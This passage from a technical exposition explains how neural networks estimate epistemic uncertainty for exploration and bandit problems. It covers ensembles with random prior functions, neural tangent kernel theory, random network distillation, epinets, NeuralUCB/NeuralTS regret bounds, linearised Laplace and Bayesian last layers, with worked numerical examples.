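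The artificial problems had two classes, and random networks with two hidden layers of 50 units produced the labels. In the main comparison, each input had 100 numbers, the training sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 examples, and each ensemble had 100 members. On single predictions, no ensemble was statistically distinguishable from one network. On joint predictions, ordinary ensembles did somewhat better than one network, and adding prior functions improved them significantly. With small training sets and little label noise, ordinary ensembles scored close to a model that always gave both classes equal probability. The size of the prior functions mattered, but any roughly suitable size worked.

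They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 images with 10, 100, 1,000 and 50,000 training examples. Each member was a standard image network with 11 convolutional blocks, and each prior function was a small random network with three convolutional layers. Prior functions again left single predictions about as good as before but made joint predictions much better. The gain was larger with fewer training images, as expected of a prior, and larger with 100 members than with ten. The team had tuned the penalty on large weights for ordinary ensembles, so the comparison didn't favour prior functions.

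The prior functions barely helped in the earlier test, which used all 50,000 images and changed labels in five of the ten classes. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that small random networks make poor priors for such data. The large training set may be another reason, because a prior has little influence when there is that much data.

These experiments may also explain why Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who used small ensembles and scored single predictions, found resampling harmful. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels randomised, resampling could worsen the single predictions of small ensembles, but it improved those of larger ones and clearly improved joint predictions.

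All these scores measure predictions on inputs like the training data. An exploring agent often needs to compare options unlike any it has tried, so good joint predictions here are encouraging but indirect evidence of good exploration. The small linear bandit described earlier supports priors more directly, because its agents chose their own data, but it tested only linear models.

### Two kernels in a very wide network

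Trained ensembles have an exact theory when the networks' hidden layers are infinitely wide. The theory uses two kernels, functions that measure how closely two inputs are related. The starting kernel $k_0(x, x')$ is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ when the weights are random. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ is the inner product of the two inputs' gradient features, and it measures how much a training step at one input moves the prediction at the other.

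If $f_0$ is a network before training, $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ their outcomes, then training to convergence with squared error and no penalty gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + w(x)^\top\big(y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad w(x) = \Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The trained network is its random starting function plus a correction. The vector $w(x)$ determines how much of the error at each training point carries over to $x$. Since only $f_0$ differs between members, their variance at $x$ is

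$$k_0(x,x) - 2\,w(x)^\top k_0(X,x) + w(x)^\top k_0(X,X)\,w(x).$$

The posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $k_0$ and noise-free data has the same form, but with $w(x)$ computed from $k_0$ instead of $\Theta$. An ordinary wide ensemble uses both kernels, so its predictions follow a Gaussian process that is a posterior only if one kernel is a multiple of the other.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain where the mismatch comes from. The starting kernel equals the last layer's contribution to $\Theta$. Training also moves the earlier layers, which contribute the rest, $\Theta - k_0$, but the random starting function contains no variation to match it. They therefore add the missing variation to each member as a fixed random function:

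$$\delta(x) = \nabla_W f_{W_0}(x)^\top\, W^* .$$

Here $W_0$ denotes the member's starting weights, and $W^*$ is a second, independent set of random weights with the last layer set to zero. The function $\delta$ has covariance $\Theta - k_0$, so $f_0 + \delta$ has covariance $\Theta$. The trained members are then exact draws from the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $\Theta$. Adding $\delta$ requires negligible extra computation.

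A case with one training point $a$ and one new point $b$ shows the size of the effect. Let $k_0$ be 1 at each point and 0.8 between them, and let $\Theta$ be 2 at each point and 1.2 between them. Then $w(b) = 1.2/2 = 0.6$, and the variances at $b$ are:

| | Before training | After training on $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 1 | 1 − 2(0.6)(0.8) + 0.6² = 0.40 |
| Posterior with prior $k_0$ | 1 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 |
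| Posterior with prior $\Theta$ | 2 | 2 − 1.2²/2 = 1.28 |

He et al. prove that this order always holds, apart from ties. The weights computed from $k_0$ minimize the variance formula, so an ordinary ensemble, which uses different weights, cannot have a smaller variance than the posterior with prior $k_0$. Replacing $k_0$ with $\Theta$ in the formula while keeping the same $w(x)$ adds the variance contributed by $\delta$, which cannot be negative.

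The repaired ensemble is therefore never more confident than the ordinary one, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, because either prior could be wrong for a particular problem. The theory also shows that an ordinary ensemble can remain uncertain away from the data. If $b$ were unrelated to $a$ under both kernels, the ordinary ensemble's variance at $b$ would stay at 1. Its variance cannot collapse to zero everywhere in this limit, where training barely changes any individual weight and there is no penalty.

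An ordinary prior function does not remove the mismatch either. If it is an independent random network of the same design, its covariance is also $k_0$, so adding it only doubles the variance at every input. Its benefit in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments must therefore come from something this limit leaves out, such as a penalty on large weights, or from a prior function with a different design or scale.

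He and colleagues tested their repair on real networks. On a one-dimensional curve with 20 training points in two clusters, only the repaired ensemble matched the exact posterior with prior $\Theta$, and the others were overconfident away from the data. They also trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and tested them on a mix of digits and letters, counting every prediction for a letter as an error. Among predictions made with at least 60% confidence, the repaired ensembles had an error rate more than 15% lower than the others. Their error on ordinary digits was about 0.2% higher.

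The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. In a test on flight delays, the team trained the ensembles on the first 700,000 flights of 2008. The repaired ensembles did slightly worse on the flights that came next and better on those much later in the year. On colour photographs mixed with images of house numbers, there was no clear difference in how confidently the ensembles made errors. He et al. also report that changing the scale of the prior could increase accuracy on familiar inputs but reduce caution on unfamiliar ones, or the reverse, so the programmer still has to tune it.

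### Predicting a random network

An ensemble takes as much compute as all its members combined. Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced for exploration in reinforcement learning, needs only two networks. The target network has fixed random weights. The predictor starts from different random weights and learns to reproduce the target's output at every input the agent has encountered. The exploration bonus is the squared difference between their outputs. It should be small for familiar inputs and large for new ones, but for years nobody knew exactly what it measured.

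Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that half the expected squared error between predictor and target equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble, if the networks are infinitely wide and the predictor, target and ensemble members all have the same design.

The proof uses the formula for a trained wide network. Let $u_0$ be the predictor before training, $u_\infty$ the predictor after it and $g$ the target. Then

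$$u_\infty(x) - g(x) = \big(u_0(x) - g(x)\big) - w(x)^\top\big(u_0(X) - g(X)\big).$$

This is what an ensemble member would predict if its starting function were $u_0 - g$ and every outcome were zero. The squared error is halved because the difference of two independent random networks has covariance $2k_0$, twice that of a single network. In the example with points $a$ and $b$, the squared error at $b$ averages 0.80, and half of that is 0.40, the same as the ensemble's value.

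In practice each of the two networks usually has many outputs, and the bonus averages the squared error over them. Zanger and colleagues prove that with $K$ outputs, half this average has the same distribution as the variance estimated from $K+1$ separate ensemble members, so one predictor with 99 outputs would replace 100 networks. The result requires the outputs to be independent. Because they share all their hidden layers, they are independent only at infinite width.

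The method never uses the rewards. This makes no difference for an ordinary wide ensemble, whose variance also depends only on the inputs, but it means the error does not reflect noise in the outcomes. In the linear example, a predictor that fits the target exactly at A has zero error there after a single trial, although the exact variance is still 0.5. The main theorems assume noise-free data, and Zanger and colleagues say extending them to noisy data is straightforward.

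They also build a variant that matches a posterior by replacing the target with the same kind of random function that He and colleagues add to their ensembles. The initial difference between predictor and target then has covariance $\Theta$, and the trained difference is an exact draw from the posterior with prior covariance $\Theta$, shifted to have mean zero. At $b$, its variance is 1.28. If the networks have several outputs, an agent can do Thompson sampling by picking one output at random and adding its error to the prediction of a separate network trained on the rewards. The squared error alone could supply only a UCB bonus.

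In a small numerical check, Zanger and colleagues compared 1,024 repaired ensemble members with a single such model with 1,024 outputs. The networks had one hidden layer, and each artificial input consisted of three numbers. The two sets of variances agreed more closely as the networks became wider. Zanger and colleagues did not test the variant on an exploration problem.

### What infinite width leaves out

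An infinitely wide network of this kind doesn't learn features. Its gradient features don't change during training, so the kernel that determines which inputs count as similar stays fixed. In an ordinary network, the outcomes also shape what the hidden layers represent, which is much of the reason for using a network.

In the enzyme search described earlier, networks might learn from the measured yields that two amino acids have the same effect at one position. Ensemble members that had all learned this would agree on the yield of an untested variant that differs from a measured one only by that swap. A random network distillation model is not trained on the yields, so it would still treat the variant as new. The equivalence can therefore fail at finite width where a surrogate has learned the most. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far it holds for practical networks.

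### One network with a random input

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues propose a more general way to avoid training many networks. An epistemic neural network takes an input $x$ and one or more random numbers $z$, called the epistemic index. Variation in its prediction $f(x, z)$ as $z$ changes expresses epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary ensemble is an example in which $z$ is the number of the ensemble member.

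To make a joint prediction, the program draws one $z$ and multiplies the probabilities the network gives each label under that $z$. It repeats this for many draws of $z$ and averages the products. In the earlier rabbit-or-duck example, a network short of data could predict "rabbit" when $z$ is positive and "duck" when it is negative, so two answers to the same drawing under the same $z$ always agree.

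Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + g\big(\phi(x), z\big) + p(x, z).$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the large network's prediction and $\phi(x)$ are features from inside it, such as its last hidden layer. The small trainable part $g$ learns how the prediction should vary with $z$, and $p$ is a fixed random prior function. Training $g$ does not change the features, so the epinet can be added to a large network that is already trained. The large network needs to run only once per input, however many values of $z$ the program tries.

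Training draws new values of $z$ at every step, which looks like the fresh target noise that averages out. But the network receives $z$ as an input, so it can fit a different function for each value. The same trick makes perturbed targets work. In the version with noise, the target for data point $i$ is

$$y_i + \sigma\, c_i^\top z ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome noise and $c_i$ is a random direction, drawn once for that data point and then kept. For any given $z$, the noise on every data point is fixed, so each $z$ acts like an ensemble member with its own frozen perturbations.

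Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, the resulting predictions approach exact draws from the posterior as the number of components in $z$ grows. Many components are needed because the noise on different data points should be independent, and two random directions are nearly perpendicular only in a space with many dimensions. With 30 components, the correlation between the noise on two points still typically has a magnitude of about 0.18.

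They tested the epinet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against an ensemble of 100 separately trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network. The epinet had one hidden layer of 50 units and an index with 30 components. They attached it to a trained ResNet with frozen weights and trained it without target noise for 9 passes through the data, compared with 90 for each ResNet.

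The combined network had fewer parameters than two ensemble members but made much better joint predictions than the ensemble of 100. Single predictions hardly changed. Even with 1,000 values of $z$ per image, the epinet accounted for less than half of the total computation.

The ensemble in this comparison had no prior functions, whereas the epinet did. Given how much prior functions improved Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensembles, part of the gap probably comes from the prior rather than the epinet's design. Osband and colleagues did test ensembles with prior functions on small artificial problems, and the epinet still gave better results for its size. But that test doesn't show how large the gap would be on ImageNet.

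The epinet also needs a well-chosen prior. On ImageNet, its performance fell quickly when the prior function was too large. The lists of images used for the joint score contained exact repeats, which a model could exploit, but randomly cropping and flipping each repeat did not change the ranking.

Accurate joint predictions limit how much expected reward a decision can lose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the joint prediction differs from the exact one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $D$, the best action under the prediction loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward. Here $D$ is the divergence on the inputs that the decision depends on. The ImageNet scores measure $D$ only indirectly and on photographs like those in the training set, whereas an agent choosing its next trial often needs a prediction for an input quite unlike its training data.

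## How can a network's gradients measure what it does not know?

An ensemble needs several trained models to show where the data leave the predictions open. A single network can show this too, through the way its predictions respond to small changes in its weights. Let $\hat W$ be the trained weights. For weights $W$ close to them, the prediction for option $x$ is approximately

$$f_W(x) \approx f_{\hat W}(x) + g(x)^\top (W - \hat W),$$

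where the gradient features $g(x)$ are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. This first-order expansion is linear in $W$, so for small changes the network behaves like a linear model with features $g(x)$. Bayesian linear regression gives the posterior of that model exactly.

Papers on neural bandits usually write the result in terms of a matrix $U$:

$$U = \lambda I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{t} g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = \frac{\lambda}{m}\; g(x)^\top U^{-1} g(x).$$

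Here $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the options tried so far, $I$ is the identity matrix with one row per weight, and $m$ is the number of units in each hidden layer. Dividing by $m$ offsets how the gradients grow as the network gets wider. The number $\lambda$ was the prior variance in the earlier regression formula, but here it is the strength of a training penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. The result is the same as Bayesian linear regression with features $g/\sqrt m$, a prior variance of 1 and outcome noise of variance $\lambda$.

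Suppose $\lambda = m = 1$, and options A and B have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). After nine trials of A, the diagonal entries of $U$ are 10 and 1, so the variance is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, as in the exact posterior.

As in Bayesian linear regression, the observed outcomes do not appear in $U$. Here they affect the variance only through the trained weights, on which the gradients depend, so scatter in the outcomes does not directly increase the estimated uncertainty. But the programmer must supply the noise level through $\lambda$. If A's outcomes had a noise variance of 100, the correct posterior variance would be 0.92, and an agent using $\lambda = 1$ would be far too confident.

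For an option unrelated to all past trials, the formula gives $\|g(x)\|^2/m$ for any $\lambda$. This is the method's prior variance. It depends on the network's design and current weights, so it matches a sensible belief about the option only by chance.

### Two bandit algorithms

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, use this variance in an algorithm called NeuralUCB. It starts from random weights $W_0$, arranged so that the output is zero for every option, and from $U = \lambda I$. Each round has five steps:

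1. Compute the prediction $f(x)$ and the gradient $g(x)$ for every available option.
2. Choose the option with the highest value of $f(x) + \gamma\sqrt{g(x)^\top U^{-1} g(x)/m}$.
3. Observe the reward and add $g\,g^\top/m$ for the chosen option to $U$.
4. Retrain the network from $W_0$ on all the rewards so far, minimising half the sum of squared errors plus the penalty $m\lambda\|W - W_0\|^2/2$.
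5. Update $\gamma$, which sets the size of the bonus.

The theory has a formula for $\gamma$. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues kept it constant and picked the value that worked best.

*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the bonus with random draws. For each option, its algorithm, NeuralTS, draws a value from a normal distribution with mean $f(x)$ and variance $\nu^2\sigma^2(x)$, then takes the option with the highest value. The constant $\nu$ controls how much the agent explores.

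Drawing one number per option takes much less computation than drawing a full set of weights, but independent draws don't account for how the options are related. Suppose 100 untried options are nearly identical, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A draw from the true posterior is a single function, so it gives them all about the same value. The highest of 100 independent draws is about 2.5 on average, so NeuralTS favours options that have many near-copies. This matters little with the two to ten actions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it could matter a lot among the 3.2 million variants in the enzyme search.

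### What the regret bounds promise

The proof for NeuralUCB begins with the true expected reward $h(x)$. If the network is wide enough, some setting of the weights makes the linear model equal to $h$ at every option that appears in the $T$ rounds. Training also keeps a very wide network close to the linear model. With high probability, the true value of each option therefore lies within its bonus $b(x)$ of the prediction, apart from a small approximation error. If $x^*$ is the best option and $x_t$ the chosen one, then

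$$h(x^*) \le f(x^*) + b(x^*) \le f(x_t) + b(x_t) \le h(x_t) + 2\,b(x_t).$$

The middle inequality holds because the agent chose the option with the highest score. The regret in each round is therefore at most twice the chosen option's bonus. Trying an option shrinks the bonuses of similar options, so the sum of the chosen options' bonuses over all rounds grows slowly unless new kinds of options keep arriving.

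The effective dimension $\tilde d$ measures how many kinds there are. If the agent sees $K$ options in each round, and $H$ is the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between all $TK$ of them, then

$$\tilde d = \frac{\log\det(I + H/\lambda)}{\log(1 + TK/\lambda)}.$$

For both algorithms, the regret is at most of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and a term for how hard the reward function is to express with the gradient features. If the agent chooses between A and B in each of 10,000 rounds and $\lambda = 1$, $\tilde d$ is about 1.9. If each round brings two options unrelated to any others, so that $H$ is the identity matrix, $\tilde d$ is about 1,400. The bound is then of order 140,000, but the regret cannot exceed 10,000 if rewards are between 0 and 1.

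*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen under the assumptions of both papers. An adversary who fixes the options and the reward function in advance can make the bounds grow in proportion to $T$. The algorithms may still explore well in such cases, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

Part of the problem comes from the proofs' assumption that every eigenvalue of $H$ is at least some positive number $\lambda_0$. If $\lambda_0$ stays fixed as $T$ grows, each of the $TK$ eigenvalues adds at least $\log(1 + \lambda_0/\lambda)$ to the numerator of $\tilde d$, so $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $T$. If $\lambda_0$ shrinks because the options become more alike, the required width grows at least as fast as $1/\lambda_0^4$. Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*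 that the assumption fails as soon as an agent tries the same option twice, so the nine trials of A already violate it.

As with Jia and colleagues' method, the required widths are far larger than any real network's. For NeuralTS with one hidden layer and 10,000 rounds, the width condition requires more than $10^{59}$ units, up to an unspecified constant, while Zhang and colleagues used 100.

Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension by not measuring uncertainty. The further an option's predicted value is below the best prediction, the less likely their agent is to choose it. The regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and their methods did better than the existing neural bandit algorithms on several datasets. Their proof adds a small random perturbation to the network's output, but only to give the loss a unique minimum. The bound grows with the number of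 options, $K$. When $K$ is larger than the number of rounds, $T$, $\sqrt{KT}$ is larger than $T$, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a problem like the enzyme search.

### How the two algorithms performed

Zhou and colleagues first tested NeuralUCB on simulated problems with four options per round, three nonlinear reward functions and noise of variance 1. It had substantially lower regret than linear methods. A network of the same size that explored by occasionally choosing at random had regret between the two, so both the flexible predictions and the bonus seem to have helped.

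Zhang and colleagues turned six classification datasets into bandit problems, in which the agent earns 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. The table gives the number of mistakes on three of them, with the variation between runs. Mushroom ran for 8,124 rounds and the others for 10,000.

| Method | MNIST (handwritten digits) | Mushroom | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTS | 1,583 ± 199 | 115 ± 36 | 232 ± 150 |
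| NeuralUCB | 2,072 ± 922 | 160 ± 95 | 339 ± 386 |
| Ten networks on resampled data | 1,766 ± 321 | 132 ± 9 | 212 ± 21 |
| One network, occasional random actions | 1,893 ± 94 | 323 ± 33 | 682 ± 80 |

On Mushroom and Shuttle, the three methods that use uncertainty made far fewer mistakes on average than the one that explored at random. The differences among those three were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. The ensemble took more than five times as long to run as random exploration, while the gradient methods took two to three times as long.

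These results are little evidence of whether $\sigma^2(x)$ has the right size. Zhang and colleagues tuned $\nu$ between 0.00001 and 0.1, so the agent drew its values with at most a tenth of the standard deviation that the formula gives. The theorem would require a larger $\nu$. A little exploration may have been enough because each input has one fixed label.

### A matrix with one row per weight

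The running times above depend on keeping only the diagonal of $U$, one number per weight, which takes almost no time to invert. Zhang and colleagues did this for MNIST because their network had 784,100 weights, so the full matrix would have about 600 billion entries and fill 2.5 terabytes of memory. Zhou and colleagues also kept only the diagonal on real datasets, although the network in their simulations had 420 weights, few enough to use the full matrix.

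The diagonal discards the relations between weights. Suppose the agent has tried an option with gradient (1, 1) nine times. With $\lambda = m = 1$,

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 9 \\ 9 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The trials have taught the agent about the sum of the two weights and nothing about their difference. An option with gradient (1, −1) depends only on the difference:

| Option's gradient | Exact variance | Variance from the diagonal |
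|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), tried nine times | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| (1, −1), unrelated to the trials | 2 | 0.2 |

The diagonal version underestimates the untried option's uncertainty by a factor of ten and assigns the same uncertainty to the option the agent knows well. The error grows with more trials. After 99 trials, the exact variance for the untried option is still 2, while the diagonal version gives 0.02.

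The classification benchmarks may partly hide the problem. In those tests, each action has its own block of inputs, and all other inputs are zero when that action is evaluated. Each action therefore has its own first-layer weights, so even a diagonal matrix records which actions the agent has tried. In a search over protein variants that all use the same inputs, the variants share these weights, so this separation is lost. The diagonal version had significantly higher regret in Jia and colleagues' simulations, where all options shared their inputs.

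When there are few trials, there is an exact alternative. Let $k(x, x') = g(x)^\top g(x')/m$, let $K_N$ be the matrix of these values for all pairs of the $N$ trials, and let $k_N(x)$ list the values between $x$ and each trial. Then

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_N(x)^\top\,(K_N + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k_N(x).$$

The matrix now has one row per trial. In the example, the option with gradient (1, −1) has $k = 0$ with every trial, so nothing is subtracted and its variance is 2. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) gives the computation for this form as order $N^3 + N^2p$ steps for $p$ weights. The matrix is tiny for the few hundred measurements of the enzyme search, but with a million training examples it would be larger than the one for the MNIST network's weights.

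### Training from random starts

Dai and colleagues avoid both matrices by drawing a function from the posterior through training. To choose one trial, their method takes these steps:

1. Draw random starting weights $W_0$ for a new network.
2. Add to the output the same kind of fixed random function that He and colleagues add to their ensembles.
3. Train the network on all the data, with a penalty on the distance from $W_0$.
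4. Try the option with the highest prediction.

Each new random start gives another function, so a laboratory that can run several trials at once repeats the steps for each trial. Because each network is a single function, similar options get similar values, unlike in NeuralTS. Each trial requires a full training run, which is acceptable when the trials themselves are expensive. Jia and colleagues' perturbed rewards also avoid the matrix, but without a random start.

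Dai and colleagues describe the trained function as an exact posterior draw if the network is infinitely wide. When outcomes are noisy, this also requires adding noise to the training targets, as He and colleagues note, but the loss that Dai and colleagues give uses the recorded outcomes unchanged. In the linear example, that loss corresponds to a random anchor without target noise, which makes A's variance ten times too small. Adding frozen perturbations to the targets would correct this.

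The regret bound for infinitely wide networks assumes that the objective is a random draw from a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. This assumption replaces the one that fails for repeated trials. With $d$ input dimensions, the bound on the average regret over $T$ trials falls as $T^{-1/(2d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. For $d = 12$, halving the bound requires about 17 million times as many trials. A second theorem covers finite networks, but only for a version of the method that trains a linear model on fixed gradient features, and it requires a width of order $T^{24}$.

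The experiments are more encouraging. One baseline was a deep ensemble identical to the full method except that it lacked the added random function. On a one-dimensional curve, the ensemble's functions varied less than the full method's in a gap in the data, and the ensemble never reached the best point. The full method also did better than the ensemble at choosing settings for machine-learning programs.

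It found better settings than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and two Gaussian process methods for two programs based on decision trees, and about equally good settings for an image classifier. Many of these settings were categories, which standard Gaussian processes handle poorly. It also did best on three control tasks, including landing a simulated spacecraft. These tasks had 12, 14 and 20 adjustable parameters.

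Dai and colleagues suggest that the diagonal shortcut explains the weak results of NeuralUCB and NeuralTS. The example above fits that explanation, but the two baselines also differ from their method in other ways. For instance, NeuralTS draws each option's value separately, and both baselines always retrain from the same starting weights.

### Linearised Laplace

Statisticians reach the same variance from another direction. The Laplace approximation, much older than neural bandits, replaces the posterior over the weights with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss, including the penalty: where the loss rises steeply, the data pin the weights down. For squared error, the curvature contributed by one data point is

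$$g\,g^\top - (y - f)\,\nabla^2 f .$$

The second term depends on the outcome $y$ through the prediction error. The usual simplification, the Gauss–Newton approximation, drops this term, assuming that positive and negative errors roughly cancel. This leaves the sum of $g\,g^\top$ that appears in $U$. The outcomes are therefore absent from $U$ because of the linear approximation, but they would have some influence on the full curvature.

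There are two ways to turn the distribution over weights into predictions. One is to draw weights and run the original network with them. The other, linearised Laplace, puts the drawn weights into the first-order expansion. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) compared both with a nearly exact posterior, obtained from 100,000 samples, on a small example. The linearised predictions closely resembled the nearly exact ones. The original network's predictions were too spread out and no longer fitted the data.

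The normal approximation to the posterior describes the uncertainty of the linearized network, so it gives sensible predictions only when used with that model. For example, suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and output $w^2$, training has found $w = 1$, and the approximate posterior is a normal distribution centred there with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over weights drawn from this distribution, the linear version's prediction, $1 + 2(w - 1)$, averages 1, which fits the data. The original network's prediction averages 1.25, because $w^2$ lies above the line everywhere except at $w = 1$.

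Linearised Laplace also computes all gradients at the same trained weights. NeuralUCB and NeuralTS instead compute each gradient around the time of its trial and never update it.

### Rewards that are either 0 or 1

Many rewards are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user clicks on a link. A network for such data usually predicts a score $h$, and the probability of a yes is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$. The curvature for one trial is then $p(1-p)\,g\,g^\top$, so the trials no longer count equally. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$. Learning the score of a link that users click 1% of the time therefore takes about 25 times as many trials as learning the score of one they click half the time. When a score is very low, even a large change in it hardly changes how often users click.

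Bae and Lee (2026), in *Neural Logistic Bandits*, build this factor into the matrix. Their second algorithm uses

$$\lambda_t I + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \hat p_i(1 - \hat p_i)\; g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the network's estimate of the success probability in round $i$, and the penalty $\lambda_t$ adapts to the data. Earlier work used the worst case for every trial. If $1/\kappa$ is the smallest possible outcome variance, and $1/\kappa^*$ is the average variance of the best option's outcomes, the leading terms of the regret bounds compare as follows, up to logarithmic factors:

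| Method | Regret bound | With $\kappa = \kappa^* = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural method | $\kappa\,\tilde d\sqrt T$ | $100\,\tilde d\sqrt T$ |
| Bae and Lee's first algorithm | $\tilde d\sqrt{\kappa T}$ | $10\,\tilde d\sqrt T$ |
| Bae and Lee's second algorithm | $\tilde d\sqrt{T/\kappa^*}$ | $0.1\,\tilde d\sqrt T$ |

The last bound has further terms proportional to $\kappa$. These terms hardly grow with $T$, but they can dominate the bound in a short experiment. The analysis also extends to comparisons, where the agent shows a person two options and learns only which one they prefer.

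In simulations with five options and 2,000 rounds, the second algorithm had the lowest regret of the five methods tested. It also did best on three classification datasets. Bae and Lee still used diagonal matrices for all the neural methods. As with Bui and colleagues' method, the simulations test the idea better because the rewards in the classification tasks have no noise.

### When the features change during training

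The theorems for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS apply to networks too wide to learn new features, but there is good evidence that learning features helps. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of NeuralUCB that computes the gradient features once, at the random starting weights, and fits a linear model to them. This version had higher regret than the full algorithm. Dai and colleagues' linear version did worse than their full method at tuning the two tree-based programs and at searching a set of images, although a wider network closed the gap on the images.

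Better predictions could explain all of these differences. Zhou and colleagues also compared fixed and learned features in agents that explored by making random choices and used no uncertainty estimate, and the learned features again performed better. It is therefore unclear whether gradients taken at the trained weights also give better uncertainty estimates.

Once a network in the enzyme search has learned that two amino acids are interchangeable at one position, variants that differ only by that swap have the same gradients for every layer after the first. Measuring one variant should then correctly reduce the variance of the prediction for the other.

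But learned features can also make $U$ out of date. In an extreme case, A's gradient was (1, 0) during its nine trials and training has since changed it to (0, 1), while B's has changed from (0, 1) to (1, 0). $U$ still records nine trials in the direction (1, 0), so A now has a variance of 1, as if the agent had never tried it, and B has a variance of 0.1. Linearised Laplace corrects this by recomputing the gradients of all past trials at the current weights, which requires one gradient calculation per past trial after each update.

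The expansion also describes only weights near the trained ones, and recomputing the gradients doesn't change that. Very different weights may fit the data equally well but make a different prediction for B. An ensemble may find such weights because its members start from different weights, but one network's gradients give no information about them.

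## What does a Bayesian output layer capture, and what does it miss?

The last layer of most networks is linear. It multiplies the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer by a weight and adds up the results, so the derivative of the prediction with respect to one of these weights is simply that unit's activation. A Bayesian output layer uses only this part of the gradient features and treats all earlier weights as known:

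1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. For each past trial $x_i$, record the list $\phi(x_i)$ of activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Discard the trained output weights and do Bayesian linear regression on these features, using the exact formulas for $\Sigma$ and $m$.
4. For a new option, predict $m^\top\phi(x)$ with epistemic variance $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$.

The regression takes on the order of $nr^2 + r^3$ steps, where $r$ is the number of units in the last hidden layer and $n$ is the number of trials. The MNIST network whose full gradient matrix would have about 600 billion entries has 100 units in that layer, so the regression's matrix has 10,000 entries.

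### From tuning programs to NeuralLinear

*Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (Snoek, Rippel and colleagues, 2015) used this method to choose settings for machine-learning programs. The usual surrogate was a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. With this method, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of trials, which made it practical to run many trials in parallel.

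Their network had three hidden layers of about 50 units. The common rectified linear units have no upper limit on their activations, so the uncertainty could become extremely large and the search explored too much. They therefore chose units whose activations stay between −1 and 1. With 50 such units, the epistemic variance cannot exceed 50 times the prior variance of one output weight.

Riquelme and colleagues adapted the idea to contextual bandits under the name NeuralLinear. All actions share one network, but each has its own Bayesian regression on the network's features, and the agent chooses actions by Thompson sampling. The agent updates the regressions after every reward but trains the network only every 20 rounds. After each training period, it recomputes the features of all past situations and rebuilds the regressions, so the posterior never relies on outdated features.

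They suspect this separation explains much of the method's success. Several rival methods learned their uncertainty by gradient descent, and stopping the training early sometimes led to very poor decisions. One test used a linear model for which the best approximation of a certain type has an exact formula. An agent using the formula always did better than one that approached the same solution by gradient descent, although longer training narrowed the gap.

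With separate regressions, trials of one action also never reduce the uncertainty about another, so an untried action keeps its initial uncertainty. But separate regressions aren't practical for the 3.2 million variants in the enzyme search, which need one regression over all options.

### Training the features and the posterior together

In the procedure so far, the features come from a network that was trained without any regard to uncertainty. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train both parts at once. They describe the output weights by a normal distribution with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and adjust $\bar w$, $S$ and the network to maximise

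$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\log \mathcal N\big(y_i \mid \bar w^\top\phi(x_i),\,\sigma^2\big) - \frac{\phi(x_i)^\top S\,\phi(x_i)}{2\sigma^2}\right] - \frac1n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second penalises uncertainty at the training inputs, which pushes $S$ towards zero. The third penalises the distance between the learned distribution $q$ and the prior $p$, which pushes $S$ towards the prior variance. Option A has nine trials and its own feature equal to 1. With prior and noise variances of 1, the terms containing $S$ are proportional to $-9S/2 - S/2 + \tfrac12\ln S$, which is largest at $S = 0.1$, the exact posterior variance.

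With fixed features, the method reaches the same answer as ordinary Bayesian regression if training runs long enough. Its advantage is that it can learn from small batches of data, though the computation per example grows with the square of the last layer's width. Keeping only the diagonal of $S$ makes the computation proportional to the width, but again loses the relations between weights. The software package *probly* (2026) uses this diagonal version for ImageNet.

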